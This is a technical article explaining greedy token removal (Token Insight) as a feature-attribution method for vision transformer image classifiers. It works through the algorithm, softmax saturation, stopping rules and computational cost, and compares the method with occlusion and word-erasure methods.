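# Greedy token removal as an explanation of vision transformer predictions

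## How a vision transformer reads patches, and what it means to remove one

Greedy token removal is a method for explaining a single decision of an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It works on vision transformers, neural networks that cut a picture into small square patches and process them as a sequence. The method deletes the patch whose removal lowers the model's confidence most, then repeats this with the remaining patches until the model predicts a different class. Kang, Vankerschaver and Ozbulak (2025) introduced it as Token Insight in *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* and tried it on colonoscopy images. They present the deleted patches as the ones that led to the prediction.

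Researchers call this kind of explanation feature attribution. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) uses the term for identifying the specific input features that influence a prediction. An attribution is usually a score for each part of the image. It describes the model, not the subject of the photograph. If a polyp detector relies on a watermark in the corner of the frame, a correct attribution identifies the watermark.

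### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer. The most relevant version here is ViT-B/16, where "B" stands for the base size and 16 for the width of a patch in pixels. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and cuts it into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The model puts these numbers in one list and multiplies it by a learned matrix, a step called linear projection. The result is a vector, called the patch's token, which also has 768 numbers. The two sizes match by coincidence, since the larger ViT-L/16 turns the same patch into 1,024 numbers.

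So far the token doesn't encode where its patch was in the image, so the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector for one place in the grid. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left out position embeddings, accuracy on a test with few labelled examples fell from about 64% to 61%. They also found that nearby places end up with similar embeddings, so the model learns the layout of the grid from training alone.

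One more vector goes at the front of the sequence. This is the class token, which the model learns in training and which corresponds to no patch. The full input to the first layer is then

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

where $x_1$ to $x_{196}$ are the flattened patches, $E$ is the projection matrix and $E_{\text{pos}}$ holds the position embeddings. That makes 197 vectors. They pass through twelve layers, each with two parts: self-attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network that processes every token on its own. After the last layer, the model reads its prediction from the class token. Patches affect the answer only through what the class token has gathered from them, directly or by way of other tokens, and greedy token removal never deletes it.

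Some vision transformers average the final patch tokens instead of using a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this works about as well if the learning rate is tuned for it. After a patch is removed, the average must include only the remaining tokens, or the removed patch would still affect the result.

### Attention over a shorter sequence

Self-attention is the part that makes deletion possible. The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

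$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Learned matrices turn each token into three vectors, a query, a key and a value, which form that token's rows in $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key gives a score for how much $i$ should take from $j$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for token $i$ is the average of all the values, weighted by row $i$. ViT-B/16 runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer.

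The formula works for any number of tokens. For a complete image, $QK^{\top}$ is a 197 by 197 table of scores, and removing one patch makes it 196 by 196. The learned matrices act on the 768 numbers in each token, so their size does not depend on the number of tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the model can handle sequences of any length that memory allows, though they had in mind larger images rather than images with missing patches.

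What happens to the weights when a token is missing? Write $s_{ij}$ for the scaled score. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

If token $k$ is gone, the numerator stays the same and the sum loses one term. Every surviving weight therefore grows by the same factor:

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{ik}}$$

Suppose a token attends to three tokens with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the second is removed, the other two weights rise to 0.71 and 0.29, so the weights again sum to 1 and the ratio between the remaining two is still 5 to 2. This rescaling is exact only in the first layer. From the second layer on, the remaining tokens have different vectors because they no longer contain anything from the missing patch, so their attention scores change too.

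In practice, programmers often keep the removed token in memory, because batches of images are easiest to process when all the sequences have the same length. Covert and colleagues use attention masking, which sets the missing token's scores to minus infinity before the softmax in every layer. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the attention weights and a prediction read from the class token are exactly what they would be if the token were not there. Zeroing the weight after the softmax is a different intervention, which Covert and colleagues test separately. In the example, it would leave the remaining weights at 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.7.

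The remaining tokens also keep their original positions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) delete tokens only after the model has added the position embeddings, so a token from the third row and eighth column still carries the embedding for that spot even if its neighbours have been deleted.

A convolutional network, the older standard design for image recognition, cannot remove a patch in the same way. It slides small filters across the image, and a filter three pixels wide and three high needs nine values at every position. Jain and colleagues note that such a network needs a contiguous image, so anyone testing what it would predict without some region has to fill that region with something. For this reason, Kang and colleagues restrict Token Insight to transformers.

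### Removal and masking

Masking, or filling in a region of the image, can also be used with a vision transformer. In a photograph of a goldfinch, removing the patch that shows the beak leaves 195 patch tokens and the class token. Masking that patch with black keeps all 196 patch tokens, but one of them now represents a black square in the middle of the bird's head.

That black token still takes part in attention. It has a position embedding, a key and a value, and it receives weight from other tokens. In the three-token example, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 could come from exponentiated scores of 5, 3 and 2. If blackening the second patch lowers its exponentiated score from 3 to 2, the weights become 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22, so more than a fifth of the attention still goes to a black square. If the prediction then changes, it may be because the beak is missing, or because the model is reacting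 to the black square, an error known as missingness bias.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, accurately describe removal as feature absence without replacement. They also make the stronger claim that the shortened input stays within the model's natural input space. A model trained only on complete images has never received 195 patches, and Covert and colleagues treat partial inputs as outside the model's training distribution. The definition of removal doesn't determine whether the stronger claim is true, so the claim has to be tested experimentally.

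Deleting a token at the input removes its patch's pixels and also a place where the model can store other information. After the first layer, a token holds a mixture of information from its own patch and from other tokens, and some models use certain tokens (sink tokens) to store information about the whole image.

### Confidence, logits and the class flip

At the end of the network a linear layer turns the class token into one number per class. These numbers are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_n$. They can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. A second softmax turns them into probabilities:

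$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and the confidence is the probability of whichever class one wants to explain. To score a single token $k$, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues subtract the confidence without it from the confidence with it:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

If removing a token lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.84, the token's score is 0.06. The score is negative if removal raises the confidence, which can happen when the patch contains evidence for another class.

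A class flip occurs when another class becomes the most probable. With two classes, the threshold is 0.5. In one example from the colonoscopy study, deletions lower the probability of "polyp" from 0.99 to 0.44, so the prediction changes to "no polyp". With a thousand classes, there is no fixed threshold. A class above 0.5 always leads, but a class at 0.2 can also lead if every other class is below 0.2.

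Confidence is a poor ruler near the top of its range. With two classes it depends only on the margin, that is, the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other. Now let successive deletions each take away exactly one unit of margin:

| Margin before deletion | Confidence before | Confidence after | Confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
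| 4 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.231 |

The last deletion appears about 55 times as important as the first, although both removed the same amount of evidence as measured by the logits. This happens because the softmax flattens as confidence approaches 1, an effect called saturation. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give the slope of $y_c$ with respect to its own logit as $y_c(1 - y_c)$, which is about 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.25 at 0.5.

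In all four of Kang and colleagues' colonoscopy models, confidence fell moderately over the first few deletions and then steeply. Softmax alone would produce this pattern even if every deletion removed the same amount of evidence. Redundancy would also produce it, because when several patches carry the same evidence, losing the first few has little effect. The confidence curve alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

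Saturation does less harm to the choice of token than one might expect. For any number of classes,

$$\log\frac{y_c}{1-y_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{i \neq c} e^{z_i}$$

The right-hand side is the margin of class $c$ over all its rivals taken together, and it rises and falls with confidence. So at any one step, the token whose removal lowers confidence the most also lowers the margin the most, apart from rounding errors. The distortion appears when comparing drops from different steps, or from two images where the model started at different confidences. For example, the first token removed may matter a good deal even if its score is only 0.004.

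An alternative is to score the logit itself. DeepLift's designers recommend using the outputs before the softmax for their earlier attribution method, as *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) notes. Lerma and Lucas mostly favour probabilities, except for methods whose gradients vanish under saturation. They show that adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit can change a lot without affecting the prediction. They are writing about gradients, which greedy token removal does not use, but the same problem applies here. A deletion that lowers every logit by 2 leaves the prediction unchanged, yet a score based on one logit would show a large loss. The margin in the last equation avoids both problems. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), many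 attribution methods do not make clear whether they use logits or probabilities, but Token Insight explicitly uses probabilities.

### Necessary and sufficient sets

"The patches behind the prediction" can mean the patches that are necessary for it or the patches that are sufficient for it. A set of patches is necessary if removing the whole set changes the predicted class. It is sufficient if the model still predicts the same class when given only that set.

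A set of patches can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary. Suppose a photograph shows two goldfinches, either of which is enough for the model to predict "goldfinch". The patches of the left-hand bird are sufficient but not necessary, because the right-hand bird supports the same prediction. Only the patches of both birds together form a necessary set. Patches can also be necessary without being sufficient. If a model needs both a yellow body and a black wing to predict the class, the wing patches are necessary, but they do not produce the prediction alone.

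A set of patches is necessary exactly when the patches outside it are not sufficient. Deleting nearly the whole image will change most predictions, so a necessary set is informative only if it is small.

Greedy token removal finds a necessary set by deleting patches until the predicted class flips. The flip proves that the model could not keep its prediction without them. The method never runs the model on the deleted patches alone, so it provides no evidence that they are sufficient. Kang and colleagues go further and write that continuing to the flip identifies all of the critical tokens that contribute to the prediction. But if ten patches support a class and the prediction flips after seven of them are deleted, the set omits three patches that also contributed.

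## The procedure, step by step

Token Insight takes an image, a trained vision transformer and the class $c$ to explain. Its only operation is the forward pass, which runs the model once on one input to get the probabilities. It uses no gradients and does not change the model.

Let $R$ be the set of tokens that are already gone, and let $p_c(R)$ be the confidence in class $c$ when the model processes the image without them. The algorithm is then:

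1. Start with $R$ empty. Run the model on the complete image and record $p_c(\varnothing)$.
2. For each remaining patch token $s$, run the model without $R$ and without $s$, record $p_c(R \cup \{s\})$, and put $s$ back.
3. Add the token with the lowest recorded confidence to $R$. This deletion is permanent.
4. If $c$ is still the most probable class, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.
5. Return the tokens in $R$ in the order of their deletion, with the confidence after each one.

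Kang and colleagues write step 3 as an inequality. If $t_1, \dots, t_i$ are gone, the next token to delete is the $t_{i+1}$ for which

$$p_c(\{t_1, \dots, t_i, t_{i+1}\}) \;\le\; p_c(\{t_1, \dots, t_i, s\}) \quad \text{for every remaining token } s.$$

They describe this in words as the token whose removal causes the largest drop in confidence. The two descriptions agree because all the candidates in a round start from the same confidence. Their formula for the stopping test has a small error (it takes the maximum over a single class's probability), but they make clear in the text that the loop runs until the prediction changes.

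In Kang and colleagues' colonoscopy example, the confidence in "polyp" falls from 0.99 to 0.44, and the prediction flips after 20 deletions. The confidence printed under each step still rounds to 0.99 after eight deletions, then falls to 0.91 after 13, 0.66 after 17 and 0.50 after 19.

### A case small enough to follow by hand

Twenty deletions from 196 tokens are too many to trace by hand, so this example uses an invented image with five tokens and two classes. The model starts with a confidence of 0.96.

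| Token | Confidence without it | Drop | Confidence without it and $t_2$ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| $t_2$ | 0.81 | 0.15 | (already deleted) | |
| $t_3$ | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| $t_4$ | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.83 | −0.02 |
| $t_5$ | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

In the first round, removing $t_2$ gives the lowest confidence, 0.81, so the algorithm removes it. The second round starts from 0.81 and scores the other four tokens again. Removing $t_5$ now gives the lowest confidence, 0.46, so the algorithm removes it too. Since 0.46 is below one half, the model now predicts the other class and the algorithm stops. The removal set is $t_2$ and $t_5$, in that order.

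In the first round, $t_5$ ranked only fourth out of five. Scoring every token once and deleting the top two would remove $t_2$ and $t_3$, which leaves the confidence at 0.70 and doesn't flip the prediction. The greedy procedure deletes $t_5$ instead of $t_3$ because it scores the remaining tokens again after deleting $t_2$. Perhaps $t_2$ shows a bird's head and $t_5$ shows its reflection in a pond. The reflection hardly affects the prediction while the head is visible, but the prediction depends on it once the head is gone.

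The two drops, 0.15 and 0.35, add up to 0.50, which is exactly the total fall from 0.96 to 0.46. This holds for any number of deletions, because each step begins at the confidence where the previous one ended and the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[\,p_c(R_{i-1}) - p_c(R_i)\,\big] = p_c(\varnothing) - p_c(R_k),$$

where $R_i$ is the set after $i$ deletions. Leave-one-out scores have no such property. Those of $t_2$ and $t_5$ add up to only 0.16, even though deleting both tokens costs 0.50.

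However, each token's share of the total drop depends on the order of removal. If $t_5$ were removed first, its drop would be 0.01 and that of $t_2$ would be 0.49, with the same final confidence of 0.46. The drop of 0.35 for $t_5$ is therefore the effect of removing it when $t_2$ is already missing. It does not measure the importance of $t_5$ in general, so it does not imply that $t_5$ matters more than twice as much as $t_2$.

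### When to stop

The polyp example shows 0.50 after 19 deletions without a flip, so the unrounded value must still have been at or just above the two-class threshold of 0.5.

With many classes there is no such threshold, and the prediction changes when another class overtakes the top one. Suppose a model gives one photograph 0.48 for "goldfinch" and 0.45 for "canary". A deletion that moves only 0.02 from "goldfinch" to "canary" changes the prediction. In a second photograph, "goldfinch" has 0.60 and the remaining 0.40 is spread over hundreds of classes, so its confidence may have to fall below 0.1 before any rival overtakes it. The size of a removal set depends on how close the nearest rival was at the start, so the second set will probably be much larger even if the model used no more of the second image than of the first.

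Token Insight can also miss a token whose deletion would flip the predicted class, because it compares only that class's probability and ignores the runner-up's. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Deleting token $a$ would leave 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20, and deleting token $b$ would leave 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09. Token Insight deletes $a$, because 0.42 is lower than 0.45, and then has to continue, although deleting $b$ would have flipped the class at once. This can't happen with two classes, where the token that leaves the lowest confidence always comes closest to a flip.

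The algorithm can fix this without extra forward passes by checking whether any candidate changes the predicted class, not only the one it selects, because each pass already returns the probabilities of all classes. Vermeire and Martens (2020) do this in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*. Their search method, SEDC, blanks out segments of an image until the class changes. If several candidates in the same round change the class, SEDC picks the one that lowers the original class's score the most.

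The loop always ends, because the tokens run out, but it can end without a flip. Once all 196 patch tokens are gone, only the class token is left, and it is the same for every image, so the model always makes the same default prediction. If this default is $c$, the algorithm may delete every token without ever changing the class. Vermeire and Martens recommend limiting the number of iterations or the computing time for SEDC, and the same precaution makes sense here. An image that reaches the limit should count as "no flip found", because dropping such images from an average would make removal sets look smaller than they are.

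A related problem arises when every possible deletion raises the confidence. Under the inequality, the algorithm still deletes the token that raises it least, which gives a negative drop. Such a token should not count as evidence for the class just because it is in the removal set. Users could stop at this point, or try pairs of tokens, since two deletions together may lower the confidence even if neither does so alone. SEDC keeps its earlier, smaller combinations in the pool and can return to one that looks more promising than the current one, whereas Token Insight cannot undo a deletion.

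A token may support class $c$ even when its drop is negative. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that this can happen when a feature supports a rival class even more. For example, a patch of yellow feathers might add 1 to the logit for "goldfinch" and 2 to the logit for "canary". Removing the patch lowers both logits, but "goldfinch" gains one unit on "canary" and its probability goes up.

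### Which class to explain

Kang and colleagues define $c$ as the correct class, meaning the image's true label, which is also the predicted class when the model is right. If the model is wrong, $c$ already is not the top-scoring class, so the stopping condition holds before the first deletion and the removal set is empty. As written, the algorithm therefore explains only correct predictions. This is a limitation for a method meant to reveal when a model relies on the wrong signals, because errors are often the cases people most want to understand.

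The simplest fix is to set $c$ to the predicted class, whether or not it is correct. Related deletion methods already do this. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) deletes words from the input of language models and never uses the true label. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) deletes pixels. It uses the predicted class because it trains new classifiers on the reduced images, and a search guided by the true label would leak information about the right answer into the training data.

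For a tiger that the model labels "tiger cat", this version answers the question "why tiger cat?" by finding patches without which the label changes to something else. The new label could be "tiger", but it could also be "zebra". Someone who is debugging the model may prefer to ask "why not tiger?". For this purpose, Vermeire and Martens offer a variant called SEDC-T, in which the user names a target class. At each step it picks the segment whose removal gives the largest value of

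$$p_{\text{target}} - p_{\text{predicted}},$$

and it stops only when the target class leads. They applied it to 2,121 misclassified images with the true class as the target and a limit of 15 seconds per image. It reached the target in 86% of cases. Many of the failures were images with two objects in them, such as a small computer mouse on a desk. In one of these, the model did not predict "mouse" even when the segments with the mouse were the only ones left. Deletion can take away evidence for the wrong class, but it can't supply evidence for the right one.

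When a model misclassifies an image, the search can be run for the wrong class that the model chose or for the true class that it missed. The results can differ, so it is worth running both. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests its search method both ways on 2,000 misclassified images per model.

### Probability, logit or margin

Scoring by the margin over all rivals instead of the confidence would leave the removal set unchanged, apart from ties and rounding, but it would change the relative sizes of the steps. In the five-token example, the confidence drops by 0.15 and then 0.35, while the margin falls by 1.73 and then 1.61. Measured by the margin, the two deletions did about the same damage, with the first doing slightly more.

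The same conversion works for the polyp image because there are only two classes and Kang and colleagues print the confidence after every deletion. The margin is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, computed here from the rounded confidences.

| Deletions | Confidence | Confidence drop | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 12 | 0.97 to 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 13 and 14 | 0.94 to 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 15 and 16 | 0.87 to 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
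| 17 and 18 | 0.76 to 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| 19 and 20 | 0.57 to 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

The confidence falls faster and faster until the eighteenth deletion, but the margin falls at a fairly steady rate. In this image, then, most of the steep part of the curve comes from the softmax.

The flat part at the beginning is different. If 0.99 stands for a value between 0.985 and 0.995, the first eight deletions lowered the margin by at most 1.1 in total, or 0.14 each on average. So in at least one of those rounds, no remaining token could have lowered the margin by more than 0.14. Yet the last ten deletions lowered it by nearly 0.4 each on average. These later tokens became more important after others had gone, just as $t_5$ did. This is a single image, and the argument fails if the first confidence was 0.999 truncated to 0.99. But the example shows that the curve is much more informative when the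 margin is available.

Computing the margin from the logits also helps avoid ties, which rounding can cause when the confidence is near 1. In 16-bit arithmetic, any confidence above roughly 0.9998 becomes 1, so many tokens may tie in the first round, and the program will take the first or last one on its list. In one of Carter and colleagues' networks, the selected pixels piled up along the bottom border of the image, which they traced to the way their search broke ties. Kang and colleagues give no rule for ties.

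The raw logit of a single class is a worse choice, because it can change while the prediction stays the same. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) therefore replaces heat maps of one logit with maps for one class against a competing class. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that switching from the probability to the raw logit worsened its attributions in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. This is only weak evidence here, because that method adds up gradients.

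With more than two classes, one can also score the margin over a single rival class, $z_c - z_r$. This can change which token is removed first. In the three-class example, the procedure would start with $b$, whose removal flips the class immediately, instead of $a$, whose removal mostly moves probability to the third class. The drawback is that the user has to choose the rival.

### What it costs

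The first round runs the model once for each of the $N$ tokens. The second round has $N-1$ candidates, the third has $N-2$, and so on. The stopping test needs no extra run, since the algorithm already has the result for the winning candidate. For $k$ deletions, the number of forward passes is

$$N + (N-1) + \dots + (N-k+1) = kN - \frac{k(k-1)}{2},$$

plus one for the complete image. In the five-token example this gives $10 - 1 = 9$, plus one. With 196 tokens, ten deletions take 1,915 passes, and the 20 deletions in the polyp example take 3,730. Deleting every token takes 19,306. Vermeire and Martens arrive at matching numbers for SEDC. With 37 segments, they count at least 73 evaluations for an explanation with two segments and 175 for one with five.

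Kang and colleagues describe the complexity as $O(N^2)$, meaning that the number of passes grows with the square of the number of tokens, $N$. This is the worst case, in which the number of deletions grows along with $N$. For a fixed number of deletions, the number of passes is roughly proportional to $N$. Smaller patches increase the computation in both cases. If the patches are 8 pixels wide instead of 16, an image of the same size has 784 tokens, and deleting all of them takes 307,720 passes, each slower because the sequence is longer.

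### Ways to make it cheaper

The candidates within a round don't depend on one another and all have the same length, so a graphics processor can evaluate many of them in one batch. Batching uses more memory but gives the same result apart from tiny rounding differences. It doesn't reduce the total amount of computation. The rounds themselves still have to run one after another, because the candidates for round two depend on the winner of round one.

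Storing intermediate results saves little computation in a standard vision transformer. Only the queries, keys and values of the first layer can be reused, because every token attends to every other token and a deletion therefore affects all the remaining tokens after that. Storage helps more in language models where each word attends only to earlier words, since deleting a sentence leaves everything before it unchanged. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) computes leave-one-out scores for such models by removing sentences or paragraphs from the text that the model consults, and saves about half of the computation by storing keys and values.

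The larger savings come from scoring fewer candidates. Kang and colleagues suggest using information from earlier rounds so that not every candidate needs a new forward pass. In the simplest version, the algorithm scores all tokens once and then considers only a shortlist of the best. In the five-token example, a shortlist of three would contain $t_2$, $t_3$ and $t_1$, and would miss $t_5$. "Lazy" greedy search has the same weakness. It treats a token's old score as an upper limit and skips the token while another candidate has a higher fresh score. This is safe only if a token's drop never grows as other tokens are removed, but the drop for $t_5$ grew from 0.01 to 0.35.

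Gu and colleagues refresh the shortlist from time to time. Their algorithm, PhaseWin, scores all regions of an image, accepts the best one and compares the others with it. It rescores the strong candidates in a small window, keeps the middling ones for the next full round and discards the very weak ones. They tested it on 5,000 correctly classified photographs, each divided into 50 regions, with a large vision transformer called CLIP ViT-L/14. The average number of forward passes fell from about 1,736 with ordinary greedy search to 872. The ranking became slightly worse, with an average confidence of 0.799 instead of 0.824 when the regions reappeared in order of rank. Halving the number of passes is worth such a small loss, but a search that relies on deletion alone might lose more. PhaseWin ranks regions by how well they restore the prediction as well as by how much their removal harms it,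 and a token like $t_5$ looks useful when it is added to an empty image, even though it looks useless when it is removed from a full one.

Gradients can also be used to build a shortlist. Feng and colleagues estimate the effect of deleting each word with a single forward and backward pass, and they report that this selected the same words as testing every deletion. However, they used text models and looked for the least important word rather than the most important. A gradient describes the effect of a small change to the current input, so the shortlist may also omit a token whose near-duplicate is still present. Running the exact test on the shortlisted tokens would correct their scores but would not recover omitted tokens.

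A smaller model can do the preselection too. Liu and colleagues used a small language model to choose half of the passages and found that this half included 90% of the ones that mattered most to a model with 70 billion parameters. Preselection with another model may be riskier for image classifiers. Carter and colleagues kept only the 5% of pixels that one network relied on most, and that network still classified 94.8% of the reduced images correctly. A second network with the same design, trained separately, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. A shortlist from one network may therefore leave out what another uses, even if the two are very similar.

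Finally, one can delete several tokens per round. With five at a time, 20 deletions need four rounds and $196 + 191 + 186 + 181 = 754$ passes instead of 3,730. The algorithm then doesn't account for changes in importance within a group of five, and it may delete up to four more tokens after the prediction flips. Carter and colleagues combine group deletion with gradients to handle the many pixels of full-size photographs, and they acknowledge that the resulting sets may be larger than those from an exhaustive search. In the five-token example, deleting two at a time would begin with $t_2$ and $t_3$, so the removal set would have at least three tokens even though two are enough.

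Kang and colleagues use only one round in their later ImageNet study, ranking all the tokens once and masking the highest-ranked ones. For a model trained with labels, masking the top token lowered the confidence by 0.06 on average, and masking the top 20 lowered it by only 0.20. Rescoring might have found more damaging combinations, but the experiment compared the single ranking with a heat-map method, not with greedy removal.

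The group can also be a block of neighbouring patches. The 14 by 14 grid divides into 49 blocks of four, so scoring every block takes 49 passes. Scoring the individual tokens in only the ten best blocks then takes 40 more, for a total of 89 instead of 196. Liu and colleagues use the same approach with paragraphs and sentences. The approach assumes that the drop for a group is close to the sum of the drops for its members, and in their tests on one question-answering dataset the two had a correlation of 0.97.

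Redundant patches break this assumption, since deleting $t_2$ and $t_5$ together lowers the model's output by 0.50, and deleting them separately by only 0.16. If both are in the same block, deleting the block exposes evidence that single deletions hide. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) provides some support for working with blocks. It measures how the prediction changes when only a random tenth of the tokens is kept, and it keeps them in square blocks because keeping tokens drawn evenly from the whole image usually changes the prediction too little. But if the bird's head is in one block and its reflection is in another, block scores miss the redundant evidence just as single-token scores do.

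## Occlusion, leave-one-out and earlier methods that delete parts of an input

Researchers were already explaining predictions by deleting parts of the input years before vision transformers existed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 such methods and shows that each is defined by three choices: how it removes a feature (such as a word, a pixel, a patch or a patient's age), which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises each feature's influence. These choices can largely be made independently, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

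Some methods remove a feature by replacing it with a neutral value. Others fill in values from other examples, or train a separate model for each subset of features. They then measure the effect on a single prediction, the error on one example or the error on a whole dataset. The simplest approach is to remove one feature at a time and record the change, which gives the leave-one-out score. Before this idea was applied to single predictions, Breiman's permutation test of 2001 shuffled one feature across a dataset and measured how much the model's total error grew. Other methods average a feature's effect over many combinations of missing features, as Shapley values do, or return a set of features without scores.

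Greedy token removal fits this scheme. It removes features by shortening the sequence, measures the model's confidence in one class and returns a set of features. How it compares with earlier methods also depends on what each method treats as one removable part and whether it rescores the remaining parts after each deletion.

Covert and colleagues trace the reasoning behind all these methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Mill advised comparing two cases that differ in only one respect and attributing any difference in outcome to that respect. Masking doesn't quite meet this condition, because it adds something to the image as well as removing part of it.

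### A grey square that moves across the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier recognises an object itself or relies on its surroundings. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability the network gave the correct class, and repeated this with the square in other positions. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the square as moving in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom. The probabilities form a heat map, and the method is now known as occlusion.

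For an image 224 pixels wide, a square of width $w$ that moves $s$ pixels at a time has

$$\left(\frac{224 - w}{s} + 1\right)^2$$

positions, provided the steps fit evenly. With $w = s = 16$, this gives 196 positions, one for each patch of ViT-B/16. Occlusion is then the same as scoring every patch by leave-one-out, except that it masks the patch instead of removing it. A square 64 pixels wide with the same step has 121 overlapping positions. Like a block of patches, it can detect evidence that neighbouring patches share, but the map becomes coarser.

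One of Zeiler and Fergus's examples shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. They also mapped the most probable class at each position of the square, and it was "tennis ball" when the face was hidden and the ball was visible, so their maps already recorded changes in the predicted class. But the dog's face reappeared when the square moved, so every score is for an image with only one region covered.

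Their other two examples show why it is useful to measure the effect on the output, since in both images the strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to something other than what the prediction depended on. In a photograph of a car, the feature responded to the text on the car, but the prediction depended most on a wheel. In a picture with several objects, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, but the prediction depended on a dog.

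Covert and colleagues describe occlusion as replacement with zeros. This is compatible with a grey square because Zeiler and Fergus subtract the average training image from every input, so zero stands for the average colour at that point. Later, Zhou and colleagues filled the gap with random pixels, and Zintgraf and colleagues sampled content that would be plausible given the rest of the image. All of these versions leave something in the gap, which Kang and colleagues call the primary difference between occlusion and Token Insight. Token Insight's repeated scoring is at least as large a change, and it is independent of how the input is deleted, since one could repeat the grey-square test after each deletion or remove tokens one at a time without repeating the scoring.

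### Erasing words

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the same kind of test to language models. They erased single words, single units inside a network, or single entries of the vectors that represent words. Their score for a word $w$ is the relative increase in the model's loss when the word is missing:

$$I(w) = \frac{L_{-w} - L}{L}, \qquad L = -\log p_{\text{correct}}$$

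Their printed formula swaps the terms in the numerator, but their reported scores match the version given here. They average the score over all test examples that contain the word.

On this scale, a fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.98 scores 1.0, the same as a fall from 0.50 to 0.25. When the model is nearly certain, a deletion can therefore score highly even if it barely changes the model's confidence. For one model of film reviews, "masterpiece" scored 104 and "flawless" 9.6. Part of that gap may come from how certain the model was about the reviews containing each word.

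Scores can also be negative, with a lower limit of −1. The word "revelatory" scored −0.90 in a negative review that called a film flat but praised one actor. Erasing it cut the model's loss by 90%, because the word had been pulling the prediction towards a positive rating. Li and colleagues used such cases to study the model's mistakes.

They also found an early example of hidden redundancy. In models that used GloVe word vectors, entry 31 of the vector had by far the highest score in almost every task. When they deleted it and retrained the models, entry 26 became dominant instead. When they deleted both, the importance spread over many entries, and the retrained models performed as well as before. A top leave-one-out score therefore doesn't mean that the information is irreplaceable. However, retraining can change which entries a model relies on, so the experiment shows what a model can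 learn to use rather than what the original model could have used without retraining.

Their other method is much closer to greedy token removal. It looks for the smallest set of words $D$ whose removal from a text $e$ changes the label:

$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{label}(e - D) \neq \text{label}(e)$$

The label is the one the model assigned, whether or not it is correct. Trying every combination of words to erase is impossible for a 120-word review, so Li and colleagues trained a second network, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy keeps or erases each word in the text. If the label changes, the policy receives a reward of $1/|D|$, where $|D|$ is the number of erased words, so the reward is 0.5 for two words and 0.1 for ten. Otherwise it receives nothing. A small penalty for switching between keeping and erasing favours whole phrases. The classifier doesn't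 change during the search.

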